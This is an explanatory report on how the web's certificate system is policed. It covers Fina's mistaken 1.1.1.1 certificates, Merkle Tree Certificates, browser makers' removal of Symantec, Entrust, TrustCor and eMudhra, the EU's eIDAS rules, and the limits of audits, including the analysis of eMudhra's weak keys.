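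Fina said it had been testing its systems and someone had entered the wrong address. The certificates fit that explanation, since one named an invented organisation, TEST D.D., and most of the domains listed alongside 1.1.1.1, such as test11.hr, did not exist. But Fina had used its real signing keys and had evidently not checked who controlled the address. A public *Incident Report* listed certificates by serial number and identified apparent violations of the industry's rules and Fina's own.

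The danger depended on which root store a device used. Microsoft's root store and that of an EU trust service provider included Fina by default. Those of Android, Apple, Mozilla and Chrome did not, so people who relied on them with their default settings were not exposed. Fina was tiny, but as with DigiNotar, its size did not limit the harm it could do. Unmitigated Risk counted about 201 unexpired certificates from the unit that signed the certificates in the report, a negligible share of the web's total.

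To exploit the error, an attacker would have needed one of the private keys, a victim whose software trusted Fina, and a way to intercept the victim's traffic. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had done this. Old routing records showed no sign that anyone had diverted traffic meant for 1.1.1.1, but Cloudflare admits that it probably would not have detected an attacker positioned between a user and its servers. Fina said that the private keys had never left its control and that it had destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify this.

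The response took three days:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September, 05:23 | A post on the discussion site Hacker News reports a possible unauthorised certificate. |
| 2 September, 04:50 | Cloudflare receives a report through its bug-reporting programme and misjudges it. |
| 3 September, 02:35 | Cloudflare receives another report and misjudges that too. |
| 3 September, 10:59 | A message on a public mailing list reaches the right team. |
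| 3 September, 12:08 | Cloudflare declares an incident and soon alerts Fina, Microsoft and the EU provider. |
| 3 September, 21:27 | Microsoft tells Cloudflare that it is blocking the certificates. |
| 4 September, 06:13 to 06:33 | Fina revokes the last three certificates. |

Cloudflare had all the certificates revoked less than 19 hours after it declared an incident. Its monitoring had been failing for longer, and Cloudflare takes the blame, writing "We failed three times." First, its monitoring system did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. Second, it lacked filters to pick out suspicious certificates from the huge number it orders for itself, and its staff could not keep up by hand. Third, because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all its domains.

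Few companies could have been better prepared than Cloudflare, which operates logs and runs a monitoring service for others. The noise is probably the hardest of the three faults to fix. A shop with one website can read every alert, but a company with many domains needs an accurate, current list of the certificates it has ordered to recognise one it didn't order.

The discovery also involved luck. Most DNS software does not require proof that a certificate was logged, so Fina's certificates could have worked with that software without appearing in a log. Fina's explanation seems to treat publishing them as part of the mistake. Cloudflare disagrees that publishing test certificates is a mistake, and it has urged root store maintainers to consider requiring every authority they include to log its certificates.

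### Certificates that cannot exist outside a log

Engineers are now redesigning certificates so that authorities cannot issue them without logging them, mainly to limit the certificates' size. A powerful enough quantum computer could forge today's signatures, and the signatures that would resist it are much longer. According to Let's Encrypt, switching from a common current method to ML-DSA-44, one of the more compact new ones, would increase a signature from 64 to 2,420 bytes and a public key from 64 to 1,312.

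Opening a secure page typically takes five signatures and two public keys, and two of the signatures come from the logs. The new method would increase their combined size from 448 bytes to 14,724. Let's Encrypt cites Cloudflare research showing that a meaningful share of connections fail at that size and the rest slow down.

Merkle Tree Certificates usually need only one signature, one public key and one inclusion proof. Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Merkle Tree Certificates*, are drafting the standard. In simplified form, it works like this:

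1. The authority keeps a tree of all the certificates it issues. It adds new ones in batches and signs the top of the tree once per batch.
2. The browser's maker sends recent tree heads to browsers in the background.
3. When a browser connects, the website's server sends a certificate that has an inclusion proof where the authority's signature used to be.
4. The browser works out the root from the proof and compares it with the tree head it already has.

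Cloudflare published one of its test certificates, whose proof is seven hashes totaling 224 bytes. If a browser has not received a recent tree head, the server instead sends a larger certificate that the browser can check immediately.

Under this design, a certificate that isn't in the tree has no proof and does not work. By contrast, Let's Encrypt describes today's logging as "bolted on after the fact". The design also makes the separate timestamps unnecessary, because the authority has to put the certificate in the tree before anyone can use it.

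However, each authority now runs the log of its own certificates, which could make a split view easier to arrange. Under the draft, other organisations check that the authority's tree is growing correctly, and some keep a full copy, before they cosign its tree heads. An attacker would therefore have to corrupt the cosigners as well as the authority. In May 2026, Google announced that it would take applications from July for trial cosigners to be tested in Chrome (Clements, 2026, *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*). Apple has adopted a three-cosignature rule and a seven-day validity rule (Ivezic, 2026, *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI*). Cosigning is a better defence than gossip because the comparison takes place before a browser accepts the certificate.

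Chrome and Cloudflare are still testing Merkle Tree Certificates on real traffic, with a conventional certificate as a backup for each one. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes plans for established log operators to help launch public Merkle Tree Certificates in the first quarter of 2027. A new root store for other authorities is planned for the third quarter.

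Let's Encrypt plans to issue them in 2027 as well. Let's Encrypt (2026) says the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public funder, is contributing more than €1 million to the work. Cloudflare is setting up its own authority and has applied to four root programs (Zorz, 2026, *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*).

In December 2026, Cloudflare moved its deadline for fully adopting quantum-resistant cryptography from 2029 to the end of 2027. Ferreira (2026), in *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*, connects the decision to concern that AI will help break current methods. Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue quantum-resistant certificates by the end of March 2027. According to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026), 73% of human connections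 to its network already use quantum-resistant methods to agree on encryption keys, but still rely on conventional certificates to prove a site's identity. Feisty Duck's *Web PKI Reimagined with Merkle Tree Certificates* warns that the change will add complexity, because two systems for issuing certificates will have to run side by side.

The redesign does not stop an authority from putting a false certificate in its tree. Fina's staff could still have typed 1.1.1.1 into the new system, and a monitor would still have had to notice. Google is exploring a further change, in which authorities would publish lasting proof of each check that an applicant controls a domain, and anyone could verify that proof. If such a rule had existed and also covered numerical addresses, an outsider could have seen that Fina had no valid proof for 1.1.1.1 without asking Cloudflare whether it had ordered the certificates.

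## How do browser makers force certificate authorities to comply?

Browser makers can punish a certificate authority that signs a false certificate by having their browsers reject its certificates, since few websites would buy certificates that fail in Chrome or Safari. Someone who finds the false certificate in a public log cannot do this. Browser makers are therefore gatekeepers, able to refuse a product on behalf of many users at once, and there is no obvious equivalent for AI agents.

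Each of the main browser and operating system makers has a root program, the team and rules it uses to decide which certificate authorities its software trusts. Google launched Chrome's program only in 2022. Before that, Chrome mostly relied on the operating system's list of trusted authorities and added its own restrictions, as it did with WoSign.

### What an authority agrees to

Most of the technical rules are the CA/Browser Forum's Baseline Requirements, the industry's shared minimum. According to Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), no single organisation can grant exceptions to them, and that includes Google. The policy adds further conditions, several of which would have made the failures of the 2010s harder to hide:

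- An authority must notify Google at least 30 days before a sale, where the law allows, and must not assume that the buyer inherits its place in the root store. WoSign had concealed its purchase of StartCom.
- It needs Google's approval before it gives an outside organisation control of an intermediate certificate.
- Since June 2026, it has had to put every precertificate in a public log before issuing the real certificate.
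- An outside auditor must examine it every year, although audits have missed serious faults.

Google keeps an authority only as long as its value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk, and it measures value mainly by how much the web uses the authority's certificates. An authority with few customers therefore offers little value to justify the risk its keys pose to every website. DigiNotar would have struggled to pass this test even before the break-in.

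The root programs share a public register, the Common CA Database, where authorities list their root and intermediate certificates and file their audit reports. Mozilla gives authorities one week to add a new intermediate. If a certificate in the logs depends on an intermediate that is missing from the database, an outsider has a reason to ask questions. The companies are also few enough to supervise closely. Google's *Chrome Browser Update* counted 49 in Chrome's root store in 2023.

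### Incident reports

An authority that breaks a rule has to report it on Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker, "regardless of perceived impact". The report follows a standard form and includes a timeline, the number of certificates affected, the root cause and a list of repairs with due dates. If the authority misses a deadline, such as the one for revoking faulty certificates, it has to file a second report about the delay.

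eMudhra, an Indian authority, filed a report in May 2025 about a lapse that harmed nobody. It had created 24 intermediate certificates and entered them in the database two days late. *eMudhra*, by the company's naveen.ml, traces the cause by asking "why" five times. The entry was late because a second employee's review was late. The review had no deadline because nobody had built Mozilla's one-week rule into the procedure.

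Anyone with a Bugzilla account can question the authority about its report. Reviewers made eMudhra start this report again because it had used an outdated form. In the new version, eMudhra said it had no related incidents. The reviewers pointed to a similar incident from not long before, whose promised repairs had evidently failed, and asked how eMudhra learned from other authorities' mistakes. eMudhra conceded that it had no coordinated way of doing so and promised monthly reviews. The report closed about two months after it opened.

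Outsiders rarely see how a certificate authority handles a disaster, so its handling of minor faults is the next best evidence. That is why two months of correspondence about a two-day delay is useful, even if it looks pedantic. Routine reporting also weakens the incentive to stay silent. In the earlier example, where admitting a fault lost an authority a fifth of its business, silence was the better choice if the chance of being caught was below 20%. If admissions become so ordinary that each loses only a hundredth of the business, silence is better only if that chance is below 1%. The figures are invented, but public logs and less damaging admissions both push an authority towards honesty.

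When questions are not enough, a root program can choose among several penalties:

- It can order an extra audit, for example to confirm a repair.
- It can withdraw Extended Validation status, as Google did with TURKTRUST.
- It can shorten the period for which it accepts the authority's certificates.
- It can set a date after which new certificates from the authority fail, while existing ones continue to work.
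- It can block the authority's keys, so that every certificate that depends on them fails at once.

The last two are forms of distrust, in which a root program stops accepting some or all of an authority's certificates. The DigiNotar case showed that browser makers would distrust a small company. Symantec, an American security company, was a much harder case.

### Symantec, 2015 to 2018

As of January 2015, Symantec and its brands, including VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust, had issued more than 30% of all valid certificates. That September, a certificate for Google's domain that Google had not requested appeared in the public logs. Symantec told SecurityWeek and others that its staff had made such certificates only for testing.

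Symantec's first investigation found 23 test certificates, which affected five organisations. Symantec called this an "exhaustive review", according to *Symantec Test Cert Misissuance Incident* (Wilson, 2015). But *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Sleevi's team at Google found several more certificates in a few minutes, using only the logs. Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates covering 76 domains, plus more than 2,400 for domains that nobody had registered. The practice went back to 2009, according to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, although test certificates for unregistered domains broke no industry rule until April 2014.

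Google's first penalty was mild. From June 2016, Chrome accepted new Symantec certificates only if they were in the public logs, a condition it extended to all authorities in 2018.

The second scandal began on 19 January 2017 with a post on Mozilla's public mailing list. An independent researcher had found 108 improper Symantec certificates, according to Boing Boing (2017). Google started asking questions, and with each set of answers the number of certificates in question grew, from an initial 127 to at least 30,000, issued over several years.

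Symantec had let at least four outside companies use its systems to issue certificates, much as Comodo had done with the partner whose account an attacker took over. Symantec had not supervised these companies properly. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) adds that Symantec had known about their security deficiencies for some time.

Symantec strongly objected, maintaining that only the 127 certificates were improper. Both numbers are defensible. The larger one covers certificates that relied on the partners' checks, which nobody could vouch for, so it measures how many were doubtful and is a poor guide to how many were false. The difference hardly matters for a browser, because it cannot distinguish the correct doubtful certificates from the false ones.

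In March 2017, Google proposed lowering the maximum age of the Symantec certificates Chrome would accept from 33 months to nine over six releases. New Symantec certificates would be valid for at most nine months, and Symantec would lose Extended Validation status for at least a year. Böck (2017) called the steps "very severe" in *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates*.

Many of the people who objected ran websites. One developer could not tell from the schedule when his site would break, and asked whether Chrome could start with milder warnings. Sleevi replied that browsers would then keep sending private data, such as login cookies, over connections that might not be secure. Another participant noticed that the announcement and the technical document defined a certificate's age differently. A former StartCom customer, whose sites had lost their certificates once before,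 accused Google of hurting innocent customers to punish a supplier. He thought it unlikely that any Symantec certificate would ever cause harm, and wanted Google to make Symantec repeat its checks under audit.

The complaint about customers was fair, since they had to find and install new certificates for a fault that was not theirs. The proposal to let Symantec repeat its own checks was less convincing, because its accounts of the problem had kept changing for two years. The eventual solution was a compromise between the two sides, in which a different company redid the checks.

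The bargaining with Symantec took months. According to Markham (2017), Mozilla let Symantec propose a remedy, as it had with WoSign. By May, Markham expected a three-way conversation between Symantec, Google and Mozilla. In July, Google published its final dates for removing trust in Symantec's certificates, with the first removal eight months later than it had originally wanted.

Google had asked for an independent company to issue certificates while Symantec rebuilt its systems. Symantec chose DigiCert, a competitor, and then decided to sell it the whole certificate business. The removal went ahead in stages, which Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes:

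1. DigiCert took over issuance by 1 December 2017, on separate systems. Chrome 65 rejected anything that Symantec's old systems issued after that date.
2. Chrome 66, in April 2018, rejected certificates issued before June 2016. Google considered these the riskiest, and they also dated from before Chrome required Symantec to log everything.
3. Chrome 70, in October 2018, rejected the rest. Google applied the change to a small percentage of users first and reached everyone over several weeks.

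Site owners had plenty of notice. Chrome's developer tools began flagging affected certificates in October 2017, and Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) warned that sites that took no action would break in other major browsers too. Test versions of Chrome 70 enforced the final stage early, and many of the remaining sites replaced their certificates during that period.

The order of the steps made the removal possible. Customers could get a new certificate before their old one stopped working, and the few who ignored every warning caused problems for only a small share of visitors at first. An abrupt removal would have produced error pages across a large part of the web. Google feared that this would teach people to ignore security warnings, which would have helped attackers.

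Symantec's removal disproved the suspicion that large authorities were too big to remove, but because of its size, Symantec got a slower exit and a say in the terms. Its last doubtful certificates stopped working 21 months after the post on Mozilla's list, whereas browser makers removed DigiNotar within days.

### Removal for a poor record

In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, another large authority, although there had been no break-in or known victim. Entrust had admitted that year to issuing more than 20,000 Extended Validation certificates that lacked a required link to its policies. It kept issuing them for a time and resisted revoking them on schedule. A missing link endangers nobody, but it followed years of unsatisfactory incident reports. 9to5Google lists MoneyGram and the accountancy firm EY among the affected customers.

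Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) originally set a single cut-off, 31 October 2024, instead of a schedule like Symantec's. Chrome checks the earliest signed public-log timestamp supplied with the certificate. If that timestamp is later than the cut-off, visitors see a full-page warning. Certificates with earlier timestamps work until they expire.

WoSign could falsify its certificates' start dates, but an authority cannot choose the date on a log's timestamp. The logs that expose a bad certificate therefore also let browsers enforce the penalty. Shorter certificate lifetimes help too. Under the 47-day limit planned for 2029, an authority's last accepted certificates would expire within seven weeks of the cut-off.

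Google used the same method in 2025 against Chunghwa Telecom, a Taiwanese telecommunications company, and Netlock, a Hungarian certificate authority. The cut-off was 31 July, and Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* says Google gave public notice two months earlier. SecurityWeek reports that Google acted because the two had failed to comply, had not kept promises to improve and had not made tangible progress after incident reports.

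These removals put some strain on the reporting system, because authorities have to publish their own mistakes and Google then uses the record against them. If managers conclude that every report brings removal closer, they will report less. Google says it judges how an authority responds and whether the repairs work. That is sensible, but no published threshold separates an acceptable record from one that leads to removal, so authorities have to guess.

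Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo in 2025. As with Symantec, the customers moved to a competitor and the web carried on.

### eMudhra's weak keys

Removing an authority gradually doesn't protect users when strangers may already hold its keys. On 17 October 2026, a researcher named Wayne reported that eMudhra had generated the keys of eight intermediate certificates with almost no randomness, so anyone could work them out and impersonate any website. He proved it by signing the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each of the eight keys. Anyone can check those signatures against eMudhra's public keys without trusting Wayne or eMudhra.

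Firefox and Chrome blocked the certificates the same day, and Apple followed on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026). Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that Chrome receives its list of blocked keys separately from software updates, so users did not have to restart the browser. Much other software never checks such lists and stayed exposed until its makers released an update.

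eMudhra defended its conduct. It had revoked the intermediates within 14 hours and had never used them to issue website certificates, it said in a statement reported in IANS's *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security incident* (2026). On 22 October, eMudhra (2026) announced that it was leaving the business, which brought in about 1% of its revenue.

The questions continued anyway. By 10 November, 124 people were following the case in Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra*. In Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*, Google set a cut-off of 16 November for eMudhra's remaining root. Google had no proof that other keys were weak, but it put the burden of proof on eMudhra, which had not convincingly shown that the weakness was limited to the eight known keys.

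One case is weak evidence that careless paperwork, like eMudhra's in 2025, is an early warning of disaster. Reviewers had doubted that eMudhra learned from its mistakes, but other authorities with untidy reports have had no such disaster.

### TrustCor's connections

Browser makers removed TrustCor in 2022 without evidence that it had issued any false certificates. The researchers Joel Reardon and Serge Egelman had found that TrustCor, a company registered in Panama, shared corporate officers with Measurement Systems. Measurement Systems had paid app developers to include code that collected users' data. *The Washington Post* also reported links to Packet Forensics, a company that had sold interception equipment to American government agencies.

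TrustCor denied wrongdoing and answered questions on Mozilla's public mailing list. Its answers did not satisfy Mozilla, which stopped trusting TrustCor's new certificates from 30 November, about three weeks after the discussion began. Microsoft and Google also withdrew their trust.

Corporate ties are weaker evidence than a backdated certificate, and a court would probably not convict anyone on them. But the browser makers were deciding whether the benefit of keeping TrustCor justified the risk. An authority with an interest in surveillance could do serious harm with one certificate, used briefly against a few people, so waiting for proof would have meant waiting until someone was harmed.

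### A change for March 2027

Root programs also use their power when no authority has done anything wrong. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced on 3 December that, from 15 March 2027, Chrome intends to stop trusting authorities' keys that use ECDSA P-256, a common signature method. Visitors to a site whose certificate depends on such a key will see a full-page warning. The site's owner has a little over three months from the announcement to get a certificate that doesn't depend on one.

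The stated reason is to speed up the move to cryptography that can resist quantum computers. An attacker with a powerful enough quantum computer could forge signatures from authorities' keys. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Chrome's March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* that Google's wider plans also address the risk that attackers will store encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later.

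The change is only a partial remedy. Google recommends replacement certificates from authorities that follow CNSA 1.0, a US government standard that predates the quantum-resistant ones. Google says that a full migration will require Merkle Tree Certificates.

### The case against the browser makers' power

A few companies can therefore end an authority's business or give every affected website a deadline. Google's policy reserves such decisions to its "sole discretion" and provides no outside body to hear appeals. Google also runs its own certificate authority, Google Trust Services, so it helps regulate its competitors. When it removed Symantec, it exempted a few intermediates, including one of Google's, that independent organisations operated under their own audits.

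There are some checks on browser makers' power. Mozilla and Google discuss most cases in public, where the authority can reply, and rival browser makers reach their own decisions. A company that disagrees can also set Chrome on its own computers to keep trusting a removed authority, according to Google's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*. But public debate happens only if the browser maker chooses to allow it, and in 2017 Google complained that neither Microsoft nor Apple announced changes in trust beforehand. Overriding Chrome also doesn't help a shop that sells to the public, because the shop doesn't control its customers' computers.

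The European Union tried to limit this power with its revised electronic identification regulation, eIDAS, adopted in 2024. Article 45 requires browsers to recognise "qualified" website certificates, issued by authorities that European governments supervise, and to show users the site owner's identity. Supporters argued that people deserve to know who runs a website, and that a handful of mostly American companies should not decide which European authorities browsers trust.

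Mozilla and several hundred security researchers campaigned against the draft. They argued that any member state could approve an authority that every browser would have to accept, and could use it to intercept traffic across the EU. They also argued that browser makers would be slower to remove an authority that failed. The DigiNotar case supports the second point, because Mozilla at first spared the Dutch government's certificates at the state's request. Fina's mistaken certificates for 1.1.1.1 would have exposed far more people if the law had obliged every browser to trust Fina.

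The final law is a compromise. Its preamble leaves browser makers free to secure connections with the technology they consider best. A browser could satisfy both sides by taking the owner's identity from a qualified certificate while securing the connection with an ordinary certificate from its own root store.

Article 45a lets a browser maker act against qualified certificates if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or a loss of integrity. It must notify the European Commission and the national supervisor, which investigates and can ask the browser maker to reverse the measure. This gives certificate authorities something like an appeal, which root programs lack. eMudhra's weak keys would easily meet the standard, but the cases against TrustCor for its corporate ties and Entrust for years of poor reports might not.

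## What did audits of certificate authorities miss?

Browser makers can act against a certificate authority only after someone finds a fault. Public logs show which certificates an authority has signed, but not who can enter the room where it keeps its keys or whether its staff follow its procedures. Browser makers rely on outside auditors to check those things, and the auditors examine each authority at least once a year. Auditors had approved DigiNotar, WoSign and eMudhra before those authorities' failures were discovered.

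### What the auditor signs

Many authorities choose a WebTrust audit. CPA Canada, the professional body of Canadian accountants, licenses the auditors and publishes the criteria. Its *WebTrust Principles and Criteria for Certification Authorities* (2019) covers what an authority discloses about its practices, the integrity of its service and the environment in which it works.

In a WebTrust report, an auditor gives an opinion on an assertion, which is a statement the certificate authority's management makes about its own company. The auditor gathers evidence and judges whether the assertion is "fairly stated, in all material respects". The auditor offers "reasonable assurance", accountants' term for high but not absolute confidence.

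The assertion mostly describes an authority's controls rather than the certificates it issued. For example, *WebTrust CA Report 2022* covers the claim that Hongkong Post's certificate authority "maintained effective controls to provide reasonable assurance" that it properly authenticated its customers' information. An authority could honestly make that claim, and an auditor endorse it, even in a year when the authority signed a false certificate.

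An annual report covers up to a year, and authorities normally publish it within three months of the end of that period. A mistake made on the first day can therefore be 15 months old when the report appears.

Many European authorities instead use the standards of ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. An assessor approved by a national accreditation body certifies that the authority's service meets the standard, rather than giving an opinion on management's statement. Browser makers accept both kinds of audit, and in both the authority chooses and pays the auditor.

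### The key ceremony

Authorities create their most important keys in a key ceremony. Several employees meet in a secure room and follow a written script to generate the keys on a hardware security module, a device that no employee can operate alone. Industry rules require an auditor to witness the creation of root keys, in person or on video, but not the creation of intermediate keys that an authority makes for its own use.

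Digital Age Strategies' *Independent Assurance Report* (2024) covers a ceremony in Bangalore on 8 February 2024 where eMudhra created ten root keys. The auditors reviewed the script, tested the controls over the keys and their backups, and watched to make sure staff followed the script. A week later they gave a favourable opinion. Their list of procedures does not mention testing the finished keys, although its last item allows for anything else they considered necessary.

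### What a sample can find

The CA/Browser Forum requires authorities to review their own work at least quarterly, using a random sample of at least 3% of the certificates issued since the last review. Outside auditors choose their own samples, but the 3% figure helps show what sampling can do.

If an authority has issued one bad certificate, a 3% sample has a 3% chance of including it. If there are 23 bad certificates, the chance of including at least one is 1 − 0.97²³, or about 50%. With 100 bad certificates, that chance is 95%. These results hardly depend on how many certificates the authority has issued in total, as long as the number is large.

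Sampling is good at finding faults that an authority repeats. A 3% sample of Entrust's certificates would have included about 600 of the 20,000 faulty ones, so sample size would not explain a reviewer missing the fault. But an attacker may need only one false certificate, which a sample that small would probably miss. Public logs let outsiders check every certificate, so detection no longer depends on which ones are sampled, provided that someone knows what to look for.

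Auditors also can't sample a certificate that is missing from the authority's records. DigiNotar's intruder deleted the record of the false Google certificate, so an auditor who checked every certificate in the company's database would still have missed it.

### DigiNotar and WoSign

PricewaterhouseCoopers had certified DigiNotar under an ETSI standard. An auditor could see the interlocking doors and the hand scan that protected DigiNotar's signing servers, but the intruder came in through the website. DigiNotar's parent company said that it had followed all relevant rules, which may have been true of the rules its auditors checked.

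Mozilla stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong firm, WoSign's auditor, after concluding that the firm had missed several problems it should have found. The penalty was important because certificate authorities have no use for an auditor whose reports browser makers refuse. Without that risk, an auditor might have little to lose by being lenient with the authority that pays it.

An intruder had tampered with DigiNotar's records and WoSign was hiding what it had done, which made both companies hard to audit. Nobody at eMudhra, however, seems to have been hiding anything.

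### The ceremony of 30 April 2025

Some of eMudhra's customers had requirements about where their data could be kept, so the company planned to create new intermediate keys and export them to data centres in the United States and Europe. To move a key safely, one device encrypts it, which engineers call wrapping, and another decrypts, or unwraps, it. eMudhra added a rehearsal of this process to its ceremony. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident*, quotes the company's account of what went wrong:

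1. The hardware generated a sound key for each new intermediate.
2. The script wrapped each key, unwrapped it and stored the result in the hardware again.
3. Because of a flaw in the script, the stored key was different from the original and much weaker.
4. Each intermediate now had two keys with the same label, and staff used the weak one to create its certificate.

eMudhra's root signed the certificates. Sectigo, which had received the same weak keys, signed a second set in May 2025, so that software that trusted one of Sectigo's roots would accept them too.

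The account does not explain how the script turned a very long number into a very short one. But the rehearsal was presumably meant to show that wrapping and unwrapping leave a key unchanged, and comparing the public keys before and after would have revealed that these keys had changed. Webindia123's *eMudhra appoints KPMG to review digital certificate security incident* (2026) reports that eMudhra's co-founder, Kaushik Srinivasan, blamed human error and acknowledged that the company had lacked adequate manual checks.

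### Why 255 guesses were enough

The eight keys used a common signature method based on an elliptic curve. The private key is a whole number, d. The public key is d × G, where G is a standard point on the curve that all users share, and multiplying means adding G to itself d times under the curve's rules. Calculating the public key from d is easy, but finding d from the public key is impractical if d is a random 384-bit number, because there are about 10¹¹⁵ possibilities.

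Helme (2026) found in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* that each of eMudhra's private keys consisted of 47 zero bytes followed by a single byte. A byte has 256 possible values, but a private key cannot be zero, so only 255 keys were possible. An attacker can calculate 1 × G, 2 × G and so on, and compare each result with the public key in the certificate.

One of the eight keys was the number 4, so the fourth guess finds it. The others were 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237, so a single list of 237 results was enough to find them all. This took Helme's laptop less than a second. *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys* (Otto, 2026) reports that an AI agent later repeated the task from a single prompt.

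Six of the intermediates were for website certificates. The other two were for code-signing certificates, which identify the publisher of a piece of software.

A check of the certificates' format would not have found the fault because, as Helme points out, 4 × G is a valid public key. There was no break-in to detect either, since anyone with a copy of a certificate could work out its private key.

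### Two audits and a public review

eMudhra said that the flaw had survived two independent audits, Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*, reports. This is less surprising than it sounds. If the auditors asked whether the company had approved the change to the ceremony and generated the original keys in proper hardware, the truthful answer was yes, by eMudhra's account. An auditor who checks that staff followed a script is protected from a careless employee, but not from a mistake in the script.

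Moving keys was not a new subject for auditors. CPA Canada had added criteria for the transport and migration of keys in 2017.

The favourable report on eMudhra's 2024 ceremony also shows that an accurate opinion can be of little help. One of the ten root keys it covered later signed the six weak website intermediates. There is no evidence that the root key itself was weak, so the auditors were probably right about it. But their opinion covered one day's work, and eMudhra created the intermediates' weak keys almost 15 months later.

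Public reviewers also missed the weak keys. In May 2025, soon after the ceremony, eMudhra reported that it had disclosed 24 intermediates two days late. Given that timing, the intermediates with weak keys may have been among the 24.

In November 2025, Google noticed that eMudhra had disclosed four other intermediates, created in July 2024, about two months late. The incident report, *eMudhra emSign PKI Services*, listed their secure generation "following all ceremony requirements" among the things that had gone well. A reviewer asked how confident eMudhra was that it had no other violations. The company replied that it was confident, but that its review had focused on intermediates created in 2024, the year before the weak keys were generated.

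### Browsers and other software

Once the researcher known as Wayne had reported the keys, the browser makers acted quickly:

| Date in October 2026 | Response |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Mozilla receives the report at 20:06 UTC and finishes blocking the certificates in Firefox at 22:59. Chrome blocks them the same evening. |
| 19 October | Apple starts blocking the website intermediates. Makers of other software receive a warning. |
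| 20 October | Microsoft blocks the certificates. Mozilla announces the problem and removes the eMudhra root behind them from the list that other software uses. |
| 23 October | Apple blocks that root as well. |

Jackson explains in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* that Firefox did not need Mozilla to remove the root, because it had already blocked the intermediates. Mozilla removed the root to protect other software that uses its root list but does not receive its blocks. It accepted that some servers would stop working with that software until they changed certificates.

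Up-to-date browsers had some protection even before the blocks, because an attacker would first have had to submit a forged certificate to the public logs. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* reports that the logs contain no certificates from these intermediates. This is strong evidence that nobody used the keys against those browsers, and it supports eMudhra's statement that the intermediates had never issued website certificates.

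No comparable evidence exists for the two code-signing keys, because browsers require logging only for website certificates. India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, warned that attackers could make malicious software look as if a trusted publisher had signed it. Apple's software did not trust the two code-signing intermediates in the first place.

Programmers' tools were much more exposed. Helme lists curl, a widely used download tool, and the programming languages Python, Go and Java among the software that by default relies on a stored list of roots, does not check for revocation and does not require proof of logging. eMudhra and Sectigo had revoked the intermediates, but that had no effect on such software.

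Many programs install or update themselves by downloading a file over a secure connection and running it without checking a separate signature. An attacker with a forged certificate and control of the network could have replaced that file with malicious code. Automated build systems were also attractive targets because they download software components and often hold passwords for other systems.

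Fixing these tools was also harder than fixing a browser. Apple's *About the compromised eMudhra intermediate CAs* (2026) warns that curl, git and Python on a Mac use a separate file of trusted roots, so they could still accept the certificates until a later software update. Administrators could delete eMudhra's root from that file themselves, but the tools would still accept the copies that Sectigo had signed. To block those copies, administrators also had to delete a Sectigo root, which could make the tools reject genuine websites.

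Go, Node.js, a widely used Python package and several versions of Linux soon released updates. But many products contain their own list of roots, and Brian Fox of the security company Sonatype told Greig that most organisations have no record of where these lists are. Software that nobody updates could keep trusting the intermediates until they expire in April 2040.

CERT-In had seen no malicious use of the keys by 21 October, but an attack on a program that ignores the logs could have gone unnoticed.

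### How eMudhra left the business

eMudhra announced its withdrawal five days after Wayne's report. Its chairman, V. Srinivasan, cited the cost of compliance and data sovereignty requirements, and competition from large providers that issue certificates for free. He also complained that social media had brought scrutiny "out of proportion" to the unit's place in the company. India's IT ministry, which was investigating the incident, accused some social media accounts of "fear mongering".

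According to Otto, eMudhra's shares fell 40% in the two days after the disclosure, although website certificates were only a small part of its business. Investors probably feared for the rest of the company, which sells digital signatures and other products that depend on trust.

The company said it would help customers move to other providers and keep its revocation service running until every certificate had expired or been replaced. But Mozilla's bug tracker links naveen.ml's case to complaints that two Indian government websites no longer loaded.

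In November, eMudhra revoked eight more intermediates. Krčmář's *eMudhra zneplatnila dalších osm mezilehlých certifikátů* reports that the investigation could not document the safe handling of their private keys. This finding is more awkward for auditors than the weak keys, because an audit should examine records of how an authority handles its keys. Microsoft also withdrew its trust, according to iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens*.

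eMudhra has promised browser makers a full root-cause report, and on 30 October it appointed KPMG to carry out an external review. KPMG knows the subject well. CPA Canada's *CA/Browser Forum India 61 WebTrust for CA Update* (2024) includes it in a list of audit firms and names a KPMG employee as a member of the WebTrust task force. That experience should help, but it could be uncomfortable if the review finds fault with the WebTrust criteria, which KPMG's own staff helped to write.

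Hochstein was still waiting for KPMG's findings on 1 November and hoped they would become public. The published explanation of the flaw therefore comes from eMudhra itself.

### Checking the process and the product

Audits are most useful for checking things that leave no public trace. An outsider cannot tell from a certificate whether the private key is in a hardware device or on someone's laptop, how many people it takes to use the key, or whether a former employee still has a pass to the room where it is kept. An auditor can visit, ask questions and watch. Without audits, browser makers would have to take the authority's word for all of this.

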